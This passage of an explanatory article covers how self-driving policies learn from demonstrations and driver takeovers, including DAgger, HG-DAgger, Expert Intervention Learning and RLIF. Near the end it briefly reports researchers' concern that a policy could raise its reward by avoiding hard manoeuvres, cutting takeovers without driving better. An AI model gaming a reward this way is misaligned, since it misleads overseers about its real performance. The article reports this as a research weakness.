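The drivers also have to obey the rule themselves. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, if even one driver crosses the line, the recordings have zero probability under a rule against crossing it, so the algorithm can never infer that rule, however many other drivers took the roundabout. Methods that use neural networks tolerate violations better. Liu and colleagues made simulated robots act randomly at times, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations broke the rule. The learned policies broke it more often as that share rose, and even the most robust method did much worse at 80 percent. *DRIVE* (2025) learns "soft" constraints from expert driving,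 which penalize an action without ruling it out. This should help with occasional lapses, but not with a rule that most drivers ignore, such as a speed limit on an empty road.

Finally, the recordings need enough variety. Highway data can't show how people drive near a school, because no driver in it had to avoid a pedestrian. The drivers' destinations need to vary too. If all 20 had wanted to go right, we could learn nothing about the line from their staying on the right-hand side. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm could match the recordings very closely while inferring many prohibitions that did not exist.

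### ChauffeurNet and invented collisions

Engineers can write a rule against hitting things instead of inferring it from detours, but training never triggers the rule if the policy learns only from good driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) report encountering this problem at Waymo. Their recordings amounted to about 60 days of continuous driving and contained no real collisions. A policy that only imitated them would get stuck behind a parked car or run into it.

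Bansal and colleagues made their own bad examples to train their driving policy, ChauffeurNet. Software took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth curve from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. The policy learned from these paths how to get back on course, as ALVINN had from Pomerleau's shifted images. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers deliberately kept them. They could redraw each scene easily because ChauffeurNet worked from a simple overhead picture of the road rather than from camera images.

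They also added a penalty for collisions. For each future moment, the policy produces a map *B*(*x*, *y*) of the probability that the car will occupy each point in the picture. A second map, *O*(*x*, *y*), is 1 wherever there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is the average of

*B*(*x*, *y*) × *O*(*x*, *y*)

over all the points, so it grows as the car's predicted position overlaps with someone else's. A similar penalty covers leaving the road. With the original recordings alone, the collision penalty would soon have stopped teaching the policy anything, because a policy that copies a careful driver overlaps with nobody. The altered paths kept supplying collisions.

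This created a conflict because the policy was still learning to imitate every path, including those that ended in a crash. Bansal and colleagues gave the altered paths a tenth of the normal weight. In the final version, they switched off imitation for a random half of the training examples and trained on those with only the penalties and a few related terms. In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, every earlier version hit the car about half the time, including those trained with altered paths and penalties. The final version hit it in 10 percent of the approaches, some of which may have been too fast for any driver to handle.

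In two of 20 tests with a slow car ahead, the final version was too aggressive in overtaking and grazed the edge of the road. But it could drive a real car through turns and stop signs.

Bansal and colleagues decided what counted as bad here, rather than any driver. Almost everyone would accept a rule against hitting things, but it covers only a small part of what people find unacceptable. For example, a path that misses the sanitation worker in Chongqing by 30 centimetres would receive little or no penalty.

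### DriveDPO and the dangerous near-copy

More recent methods grade whole paths instead of penalising overlaps. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts from the danger of penalising deviations from the driver's path equally in every direction. If a driver brakes behind a stopping lorry, a plan that ends two metres short of the driver's position is safe, but one that ends two metres past it may hit the lorry.

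Their policy chooses from 8,192 standard paths, which software had grouped together from human driving. In the first stage of training, a computer rates every path in two ways: by its closeness to what the human did in that scene, and by its score in NAVSIM, a test built from real sensor recordings. NAVSIM simulates the car following a four-second path while the other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording. The score is

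collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12,

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two terms measure whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault and whether it stays on the drivable area. Since they multiply everything else, a path that fails either one completely scores zero. The policy learns to give high probabilities to paths that do well on both closeness and score.

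The second stage uses *preference pairs*, which are two actions for the same situation with one marked as better. The computer draws 1,024 paths from the policy and labels the one with the best combined rating "favour". It gives the "avoid" label to the path closest to the human's among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique first developed for language models, to make the "favour" path more likely relative to the "avoid" path.

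Shang and colleagues choose a near-copy of the human path because an imitator is likely to make that mistake. The worst path available might be a swerve into a wall, which the policy would be very unlikely to choose anyway.

These are their results on about 12,000 test scenes, with every score multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Overall score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
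| Human paths only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| NAVSIM scores only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Both, then pairs that reject the worst path | 89.3 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Both, then pairs that reject the near-copy | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| *Recorded human drivers* | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The policy trained only on human demonstrations had the lowest overall score, mainly because it left the road more often. But it caused fewer collisions than the policy trained only on NAVSIM scores, so human driving evidently contains safety information that the scores don't capture. Most of the improvement came from combining demonstrations and scores in the first stage. The preference pairs added 1.2 points.

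The NAVSIM figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the same formula was used to produce the training labels and the final scores. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, DriveDPO completed 30.6 percent of routes successfully, compared with 30.0 percent for the best of four older policies. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk.

### When a path scores better than the driver's

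Policies have since outscored people on this test. In November 2026, Rao and colleagues reported a policy that scored 95.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The drivers lost nearly all their points on progress, where they scored 87.5. The policy scored higher overall because it made more progress, at 93.4, but it drove slightly less safely. It scored 99.3 on collisions and 99.1 on staying on the road, while the drivers had perfect scores on both.

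Rao and colleagues trained a driving policy partly on improved versions of human driving. In 55 percent of the scenes where they found usable alternatives to the human's path, at least one alternative scored higher, and the policy learned to imitate the higher-scoring paths. When the human driver's score was noticeably low, slow progress was almost always the only reason.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use software that makes small changes to an expert's actions and predicts the outcomes. It labels the versions that would earn more reward than the expert did as violations. The reasoning is that if the expert does as well as the rules allow, anything that does better must break a rule.

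In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas this method learned and the real ones averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had recordings that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on cars, and they assume that the reward is known and the expert is close to perfect.

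The two approaches could give the same path opposite labels. Suppose a driver passes a school at 25 km/h, and in simulation 35 km/h would have been faster and free of collisions. Rao and colleagues would have the policy learn from the faster path. Following the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues, with progress as the reward, would mean labelling it "avoid". The faster path is an improvement if the driver was daydreaming, but the car should not take it if the driver had noticed children behind a parked van. The simulation would not show that danger because no child stepped out in the recording.

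The second version of NAVSIM's score gives more weight to the driver's judgement. According to *CLOVER* (2026), another method for training a driving policy, it waives the penalty for breaking a rule whenever the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This makes sense if the driver crossed a line to get around a broken-down lorry, but the policy also avoids the penalty when the driver was merely careless. The change doesn't help at the school, where the driver broke no rule and we don't know why they went so slowly. If the car had been driving itself at 35 km/h and the person at the wheel had braked, engineers would at least know that the person objected.

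## How does a car learn by copying corrections, and which seconds should it learn from?

The simplest way for a car to learn from corrections is to copy them. Engineers add what the driver did after each takeover to the recorded demonstrations and train the policy again. The policy then has examples of recovering from its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely contain. The seconds after a takeover are the easiest to use, because a person was driving. The seconds before it contain the car's mistake, but nobody marked when it began. The long stretches without a takeover show only that the driver didn't intervene.

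### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy has learned from people who always passed parked cars with about a metre to spare. On one street it steers slightly too far to the right, and the gap shrinks by 10 centimetres a second. After four seconds the car is 60 centimetres from the parked cars. None of the demonstrators drove that close, so the policy has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data. Engineers call these *compounding errors*.

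Mistakes can add up quickly if the car doesn't recover from them. Suppose a drive consists of *T* = 100 decisions, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and the policy gets a fraction *ε* = 0.01 of them wrong when engineers test it on situations from human driving. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, it would make one bad decision on average. If it never recovered, every decision after the first mistake would be bad too. The chance of at least one mistake in the ten seconds is 63 percent, so on average about 37 of the 100 decisions would be bad. Doubling the drive to 200 decisions raises that average from 37 to 114, while with instant recovery the average only rises from one to two.

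Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give general limits on how much worse than the human a policy can do, if each bad moment counts as at most 1. For plain copying the limit is *εT*², or 100 in this example. The drive contains only 100 moments, so this limit rules nothing out. For their own method, DAgger, the limit is on the order of *εT*, which is 1. According to Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, the number of demonstrations that plain copying needs grows with the square of the drive's length, while the number of human answers that DAgger needs grows in proportion to the length.

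### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", gathers its human answers in a loop:

1. A person drives, and the policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy drives, sometimes sharing control with the person.
3. For every situation on that drive, the person supplies the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

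On the street with the parked cars, the policy drifts to 60 centimetres from them, the person answers "steer left", and the next version of the policy is trained with an example for that position. That version will make different mistakes, so one round of corrections is rarely enough.

The lower limit holds only if there are enough rounds, the model reaches a low enough error rate *ε*, and a single wrong action is easy to correct. The error rate is now measured on situations that the successive policies reached, and a simple model may not get down to 1 percent on such a varied collection. If an expert who took control straight after a wrong action would still lose up to *u* moments, the limit becomes *uεT*. In the example, raising *u* from 1 to 20 raises the limit from 1 to 20. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive however good the expert is,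 and DAgger loses its theoretical advantage.

### Why people give poor answers without control

In the strictest version of DAgger, the car never carries out the person's actions. People steer badly when the wheel has no effect because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, they need to see how the car responds.

A common compromise is for the car to carry out the person's action with probability *β* at each moment and the policy's action otherwise, with engineers lowering *β* from round to round. This makes the steering wheel feel unreliable. If *β* is 0.5 and the driver wants to move left, the car obeys only about half the time, so it turns more slowly than the driver expects, and the driver turns the wheel further. When the car then happens to obey several times in a row, it swings too far. The recording now contains an overcorrection that the driver would not have made in a normal car, and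 the policy will learn to copy it. Pilots can similarly make an aircraft oscillate with their own corrections. Kelly and colleagues add that switching between two drivers can make a car unstable even if each of them would keep it stable alone.

A person could instead watch a recording afterwards and say what they would have done. Spencer and colleagues consider this mentally demanding and sometimes unsafe, and it wastes effort on situations that no good driver would enter. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) say in *ThriftyDAgger* that when a robot gets into a situation the supervisor would never have reached, the supervisor will find it hard to tell what the right action is without taking the controls and trying.

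### HG-DAgger: the driver decides when to take over

HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) avoids this by giving either the person or the policy complete control at any moment, and the person decides when to switch. It stores only what the person did between taking over and handing back. The policy then trains on these corrections together with the original demonstrations.

Suppose the car starts drifting towards the parked cars at zero seconds. At six seconds the gap is down to 40 centimetres and the driver takes the wheel. By nine seconds the gap is a metre again, and the driver hands control back. HG-DAgger stores the three seconds from six to nine. The steering wheel works normally during that time, so the recording shows normal steering.

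Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car, an MG supplied by the Chinese carmaker SAIC. The car had to weave along a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, in a random lane. The road and the stationary cars were simulated. One person sat in the car as a safety driver, while another, who could see the simulated obstacles, drove with a separate steering wheel and pedals. The policy received seven numbers instead of camera images. These included the car's speed and its distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane.

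All three methods in the comparison started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded human actions. Each method then had five more rounds of training, with about 2,000 human actions per round. In plain copying, these were further demonstrations. DAgger used the coin toss, with *β* starting at 0.85 and falling by 15 percent after each round, so by the fifth round the policy made more than half of the decisions. In HG-DAgger's last round, the person supplied fewer than 2,000 actions because the policy seldom needed help.

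The finished policies then drove through five fixed obstacle layouts.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares how often the policy and the human used each steering angle, and zero would mean that the frequencies matched exactly. The methods rank as one would expect, but the test was very short. Judging by the published rates, plain copying and DAgger covered about a kilometre each, so a difference of one collision could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues say that the limited data weaken the statistical significance, and they treat the result as a reason for further tests on real cars.

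Kelly and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests in a simulator, where HG-DAgger again learned faster and more steadily. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. They hypothesize that the wheel had started to feel slow and that the person's answers had got worse.

The method also depends on the expert quickly recognising and reacting to unsafe situations, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where the expert cannot do this.

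### What the moment of takeover reveals about risk

HG-DAgger also uses the moment of takeover to estimate where the policy is out of its depth. The policy consists of several neural networks that all learn the same task, and each of them proposes a steering angle and a speed. In familiar situations their proposals are close together, and where training examples are scarce they tend to scatter. If *v*₁ is the variance of the proposed steering angles and *v*₂ the variance of the proposed speeds, the policy's *doubt* is

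*d* = √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²).

The computer logs the doubt each time the person takes over. The risk threshold *τ* is the average of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues leave out the earlier takeovers because they came from versions of the policy that had trained on less data.

To test the threshold, the researchers started a simulated car many times from similar positions, some with doubt below *τ* and some above it. The car had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre when it started above. The takeovers had therefore provided a useful warning level without anyone having to define risk.

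The threshold will still miss some dangers because it is an average. Some of the takeovers used to compute it probably happened at lower doubt, when the person saw a problem but the networks' outputs were largely similar. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, and they suggest that a future system could switch to a more cautious controller when doubt rises above it.

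### Why one batch of corrections is not enough

*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the repeated rounds matter. The researchers collected corrections from people using a keyboard in the CARLA driving simulator, then trained a small network on them. The network modifies an existing driving model's actions when it predicts that a person would take over. One of the models it improved was LMDrive, which follows instructions in ordinary language. LMDrive's driving score on long routes rose from 27.0 to 35.6. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

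When Shi and colleagues removed the DAgger loop and trained once on a fixed set of data, the score was 12.7, less than half of what LMDrive achieved with no corrections. They attribute the low score to compounding errors from insufficient data. The comparison does not show how much of the loop's benefit comes from more corrections and how much from corrections of the newest mistakes.

Training on a small number of corrections could also make the driving worse. With at most 1,500 frames of human control, the car scored 26.5 on long routes, slightly below the original model, and completed 35 percent of the route instead of 47. On the shortest routes, the same amount of data helped. Shi and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples to predict takeovers properly, so it interfered at the wrong moments.

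The drivers' experience made little difference, probably because the mistakes were obvious. Corrections from experienced drivers produced a score of 35.6, and those from inexperienced drivers 34.5. With the full method, the car got further on long routes but broke more rules, and its violation score, where higher is better, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. It is unclear how far the takeovers reflect human judgement, because Shi and colleagues describe them in one place as the drivers' own decisions and in another as the result of a formula based on distance and path error.

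### Expert Intervention Learning: using the seconds before a takeover

HG-DAgger does not train on anything recorded while the policy was driving, including the six seconds of drift towards the parked cars. After retraining, the policy has an example of steering left at 40 centimetres but no new example at 90 centimetres, where it still steers slightly to the right. It may therefore drift, swerve back and drift again. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can copy the recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

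Their alternative, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the time before the takeover. It assumes that the supervisor has some idea of what driving is "good enough", leaves the car alone while it meets that standard, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. EIL learns a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Higher scores are worse, so the policy always picks the action with the lowest score. A threshold *B* separates good enough scores from bad ones.

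An engineer has to choose the *pre-takeover window*, the period before a takeover that presumably contains the mistake. With a three-second window, EIL treats the example with the parked cars as follows.

| Time | Who is driving | Assumption | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | Policy | The action was good enough | *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* |
| 3–6 s | Policy | The action was bad | *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* |
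| 6–9 s | Person | The action was better than any alternative *a*′ | *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) |

In training, the penalty for each broken inequality is the amount by which the score breaks it. For a good-enough action the penalty is max(0, *Q* − *B*), and for a bad one it is max(0, *B* − *Q*). If *B* is 0, a good-enough action with a score of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.3, while scores of −0.2 and −5 both receive none. This penalty therefore does not push the car to improve driving that is already acceptable. Spencer and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that finding the border between acceptable and unacceptable takes far fewer human answers than learning a policy that is optimal everywhere, which would need answers everywhere.

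The table also shows a problem with the assumption. The drift began at zero seconds, but EIL labels the first three seconds of drifting as good enough. A six-second window would catch the whole drift here, but after other takeovers it would label several seconds of good driving as bad.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car, which had to follow a route along a hallway and around a sharp right-hand corner. The car chose among 64 short preset paths, scoring each by whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and how far it was from obstacles and from the route. A supervisor, who had practised intervening consistently, took over when necessary. The last 15 steps before each takeover, or about 3 metres, counted as bad. The researchers chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for the bad situation for about that long.

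These are the results for the corner. The second and third columns give the number of steps before the policy could consistently take it without a collision.

| Method | Steps with the person driving | Total steps | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
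| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| *Human driver* | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

Plain copying never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger did, with less help than EIL, and it kept slightly further from obstacles, but it jerked and weaved as it drove. EIL drove much more smoothly, which supports the argument that a policy trained only on recoveries will drive as though it were always recovering. However, the test used only one corner and one careful supervisor. In simulation, EIL needed the fewest samples of all the methods, but the supervisor was a program that scored every action and took over at the same level of badness each time.

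Spencer and colleagues used the program to vary how tolerant the supervisor was. A very strict supervisor took over so early that the car rarely got into the situations it needed to learn about. A very lenient one hardly ever intervened, and the car learned almost nothing. The best results came from a supervisor between these two extremes.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, also tested an inconsistent supervisor in a simple racing game. The supervisor was a program that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so some bad driving passed as good and some good driving triggered takeovers. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human supervisor to have a similar effect.

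Some methods copy the driving that happens without a takeover, whereas EIL only treats it as permitted. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) worked with robot arms that people could control from a distance. They noticed that people tended to step in when the robot struggled with a difficult part of the task, such as a narrow "bottleneck", and handed back control once it was through. Their method imitates both the person's actions and the robot's own, but weights them differently so that the difficult moments count for more.

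### Bi and colleagues: allowing for reaction time

EIL assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough. *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2019) uses a series of images from CARLA to show why this is unrealistic. The car is already out of its lane in the first image, but the human doesn't intervene until the fourth.

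They build this delay into the definition of a takeover. If *p* is the chance of serious damage that the supervisor perceives and *k* is the reaction delay, the supervisor is in control at time *t* when

*p*(*sₜ₋ₖ*, *aₜ₋ₖ*) > 1 − *δ*,

where *δ* sets how much danger the supervisor accepts. The takeover at time *t* is therefore a response to what the car was doing *k* steps earlier. With a delay of one second, the driver who grabbed the wheel at six seconds was reacting to the gap at five seconds, which was 50 centimetres rather than 40. Nobody knows the true delay, and it can differ from one takeover to the next.

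Bi and colleagues propose two remedies, which engineers can combine. One is *backtracking*, in which the computer extends the correction back in time by interpolating between the actions before and after the takeover. Training can then use a gradual left turn that starts before the driver touched the wheel. Shifting corrections back in time matters even more when ordinary motorists take over, because their delays vary more than a trained supervisor's.

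The other remedy is to split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts where the car should be a set number of steps ahead, and the lower level chooses the action that will get it there. A late takeover makes the driver steer harder than an earlier one would have, which distorts the driver's actions but has less effect on where the car ends up. Three seconds into the drift, the target six seconds ahead is the car's position at nine seconds, by which time the driver has restored the full metre. That position is a sensible target even though the car took a poor path to reach it.

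The upper level predicts a short list of numbers that summarises the future camera view. It does not predict the complete image because most of the detail, such as the leaves on a tree, is irrelevant to the task. It learns this through contrastive learning, in which the prediction should match the camera's actual view at that later moment and not the view at a randomly chosen moment. Without the random comparison, the network could succeed by producing the same numbers for every view.

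In CARLA, the two-level policy learned faster than one trained on demonstrations and ended up driving better. Bi and colleagues also ran it on a radio-controlled truck. The policy's success still depends on the driver reaching a good position within the number of steps the engineer has chosen. If the driver needs longer to recover, the target will lie partway through the recovery.

### MILE: modelling the decision to intervene

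In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) try to explain why a person steps in at one moment and not another. Their model is based on what the person expects the robot to do next, because the person has to decide before seeing the action. In the model, people intervene if their own action would be considerably better than the one they expect from the robot, and worth the effort.

Let *G* be the value of the person's own action minus the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and let *c* be the effort of intervening. The probability of an intervention is then

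Φ(*G* − *c*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

We can now calculate how much the car can learn from the driver's silence. Suppose the car is about to pass a cyclist much too closely, so *G* is 3, and in another scene it is about to brake a little later than the driver would, so *G* is 0.2. If *c* is 1, the probability that the driver takes over is 98 percent beside the cyclist and 21 percent before the late braking. Silence is then about 35 times as likely for the minor fault as for the serious one, so it is good evidence that nothing serious was wrong. If *c* is 3, perhaps because the driver is tired, the probability of a takeover drops to 50 percent beside the cyclist and close to zero before the late braking. Silence is then only twice as likely for the minor fault, so it is much weaker evidence.

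One network learns the policy and another learns what the person expects the robot to do. Both adjust until the formula predicts when the person did and did not intervene, and the policy also learns to imitate the person's actions during interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık do not need to write down a reward, because they infer each action's value from how likely the person is to choose it. After training, they keep only the policy.

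MILE's tests used a lunar-landing game and robot arms, but no cars. With a real arm fitting an eight-sided block through a matching hole, it succeeded 80 percent of the time after four rounds of three attempts, while the other methods barely improved. It also did well in simulation, but there a program replaced the human and used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage.

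A study with ten people offers better evidence about the formula. The formula predicted their interventions more accurately than an ordinary neural network or always guessing that they wouldn't intervene. But these people intervened about 30 to 40 percent of the time, and they had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand. A motorist may drive for an hour without taking over, and may have a poor idea of what the car will do at the next junction. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model assumes people know what to expect from the robot. The model also treats each moment separately, so it cannot represent someone who has noticed a mistake and is waiting to see whether the robot will recover.

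### Does silence mean approval?

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested what happens when people wait before taking over. Human experts supervised a policy in a simple driving simulator with a highway, a roundabout and an intersection. As the policy improved, the researchers asked the experts to tolerate larger mistakes before stepping in, to imitate how people come to trust a system. Many delays occurred without this instruction, because the experts did not react in time or because they saw a mistake developing and held back to see whether the car would correct it. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

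The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL, adapted | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 40% |

EIL treats an expert's silence as approval, and on the highway its policy drove faster than all the others compared and failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues explain that the policy had learned to be far too optimistic because the experts had let so many developing mistakes pass. The assumption is not always harmful, since EIL did about as well as HG-DAgger or slightly better on the roundabout and at the intersection.

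Zhu and colleagues used a modified version of the EIL that Spencer and colleagues had designed. They first tried labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, and also tried shortening this window to five steps and labelling everything else as good. Neither worked well, so they labelled driving outside the 30 steps as good and left those steps unlabelled. The highway result therefore tests the complete method less than it tests the assumption that driving is good when the human doesn't intervene.

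Their own method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, makes a more cautious assumption. After each takeover, the expert rates how late it was on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means the car had made only a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly. A 2 means it would have crashed within ten steps or had missed a clear opportunity, a 3 means it needed help immediately, and a 4 means the takeover came too late. The method uses the rating as a measure of the expert's tolerance at the time.

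The computer then compares a 30-step stretch of driving that ended in a takeover with one that did not. It ranks the stretch with the takeover as worse only if the expert was at least as tolerant then as during the other stretch. Suppose the expert interrupts one stretch with a tolerance of 2 and lets another pass with a tolerance of 1. The interrupted stretch must have been worse, because the expert rejected it despite being more tolerant at the time. If the expert's tolerance during the uninterrupted stretch had been 3, the computer would not rank the two, since the uninterrupted stretch might have been just as bad.

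From these pairs, a network learns a cost for every action. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the total costs of the two stretches, the network's probability that stretch 1 was worse is

*e*^*C*₁ / (*e*^*C*₁ + *e*^*C*₂),

and training raises this probability for the pairs in which stretch 1 ended in the takeover. The comparisons say nothing about which of the 30 steps was to blame, but the network sees many overlapping situations, and those that often come before takeovers end up with higher costs. The comparisons alone were not enough, however. On the highway, 99 percent of runs failed until the researchers also trained the network on expert actions with random errors added, where the cost had to equal the size of the error. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the expert's corrections and to avoid costly actions everywhere else.

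When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the tolerance they had asked the experts to adopt, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34 to 58 percent, still below HG-DAgger's 85 percent. The experts evidently hadn't followed the instructions closely. Drivers of ordinary cars don't rate their own takeovers, and someone who was looking at a phone may not admit how late they took over.

Delay also harms methods that don't learn from the expert's silence. A late correction shows the policy how to escape from a bad situation but not how to avoid one. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid robot and a program as the expert, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

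Hoque and colleagues avoid having to interpret a supervisor's silence by having the robot ask for help. Their method, ThriftyDAgger, requests a takeover when the situation is unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failing the task is high. It judges unfamiliarity by how much several networks disagree. The supervisor sets a target rate of requests in advance. If the target is 1 percent, the robot asks when either unfamiliarity or risk is higher than in 99 percent of the situations it has met before. In a study, ten people looked after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, and both the people and the robots performed better with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method.

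Under this arrangement, engineers cannot assume that a supervisor who did not take over approved of the driving, because the supervisor may not have been watching. The arrangement is also harder to use in a car than in a robot arm, which can stop and wait for an answer. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres during the one second of warning that Zhang and Cho considered the minimum for a person to take over.

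## How does training push a car away from the action its driver rejected?

Engineers push a car away from an action its driver rejected by penalizing that action. They can cut the policy's reward when the driver takes over, give the rejected action a low value, or train the policy to rank that action below the driver's. Copying the driver's correction doesn't directly penalize the rejected action. In simulator comparisons, policies trained with both copying and a penalty drove better than policies trained with only one.

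### What copying leaves out

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist. Its policy assigns probabilities to a fixed set of paths, with 0.60 on a path that passes within half a metre of the cyclist, 0.05 on one that leaves plenty of room, and 0.35 on all the others together. The car follows the most probable path, so it starts to pass close to the cyclist. The driver takes over and steers around the cyclist with plenty of room.

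Training the car to copy the wide path usually means minimising −log of that path's probability. If training raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.35, this quantity falls from 3.00 to 1.05. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other paths must lose 0.30 in total, but the quantity is 1.05 however that loss is divided among them. If the narrow path loses all 0.30, it falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and the car will now choose the wide path. If the remaining paths lose it instead, the narrow path stays at 0.60 and the car will squeeze past the next cyclist too.

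In practice, training takes some probability from every alternative, and enough similar corrections would make the wide path the most probable. But corrections are scarce, and copying the driver's action makes no use of the information about which action the driver rejected.

### Treating a takeover as lost reward

One early method made the takeover part of a reinforcement-learning reward. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car at the British company Wayve to follow 250 metres of private road. The policy received images from one camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle. Its reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the trial ended when the safety driver took control. The total reward therefore corresponded to the distance the car covered before a takeover, and nobody had to supply the lane's position to calculate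 it.

A takeover lowers the policy's total reward, even though no reward is negative, because the car receives nothing afterwards. Kendall and colleagues weighted each future step's reward at 0.9 times that of the step before. If the car receives 1 per step and never needs a takeover, its future reward adds up to 10. If the driver will take over after five steps, the total is only 4.1. An action that leads to that takeover is therefore worth less than half as much as one that keeps the car on the road. A takeover 20 steps away reduces the total only from 10 to 8.8, so it has little effect on which action the policy learns to choose at that point.

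One network learned to predict these totals, and another learned to choose actions with a high predicted total. The computer added random variations to the steering and speed so that the car would try different actions. With more variation, the policy would have learned more, but the ride would have been worse for the safety driver. After each takeover, the driver put the car back in the middle of the lane while the computer trained the networks for about 25 seconds.

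The driver could also delete a trial that ended for a reason unrelated to the driving, such as someone else wanting to use the road. Otherwise, the takeover would have taught the policy to avoid good steering.

| Policy | Training trials | Training time | Takeovers over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on camera images | 35 | 37 min | 1 |
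| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 15 min | 0 |

These are the best results for each policy, on a single road at no more than 10 km/h. Still, it was the first time anyone had used deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car, and the takeovers were the only information about which steering was bad.

Kendall and colleagues saw several weaknesses in the reward. It doesn't include a destination. A policy could also increase the reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which would reduce corrections without improving its driving. And as the policy improves, takeovers become rare, so it has less to learn from.

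### RLIF: learning from when people step in

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) based the reward only on takeovers. The step just before a person intervenes gets −1, and every other step gets 0. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, but the policy should learn to avoid the emergency altogether.

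The −1 can teach that because reinforcement learning passes it back to earlier steps. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue too fast. One step before the takeover, no action by the policy can keep the driver from braking, so the car's situation has a value of −1. With the same weight of 0.9 per step, the value is −0.9 one step before the penalised step and about −0.35 ten steps before it. At some earlier point, gentle braking would still prevent the takeover. Braking there has a value of zero and not braking has a value slightly below zero, so the policy learns to brake earlier than the driver did.

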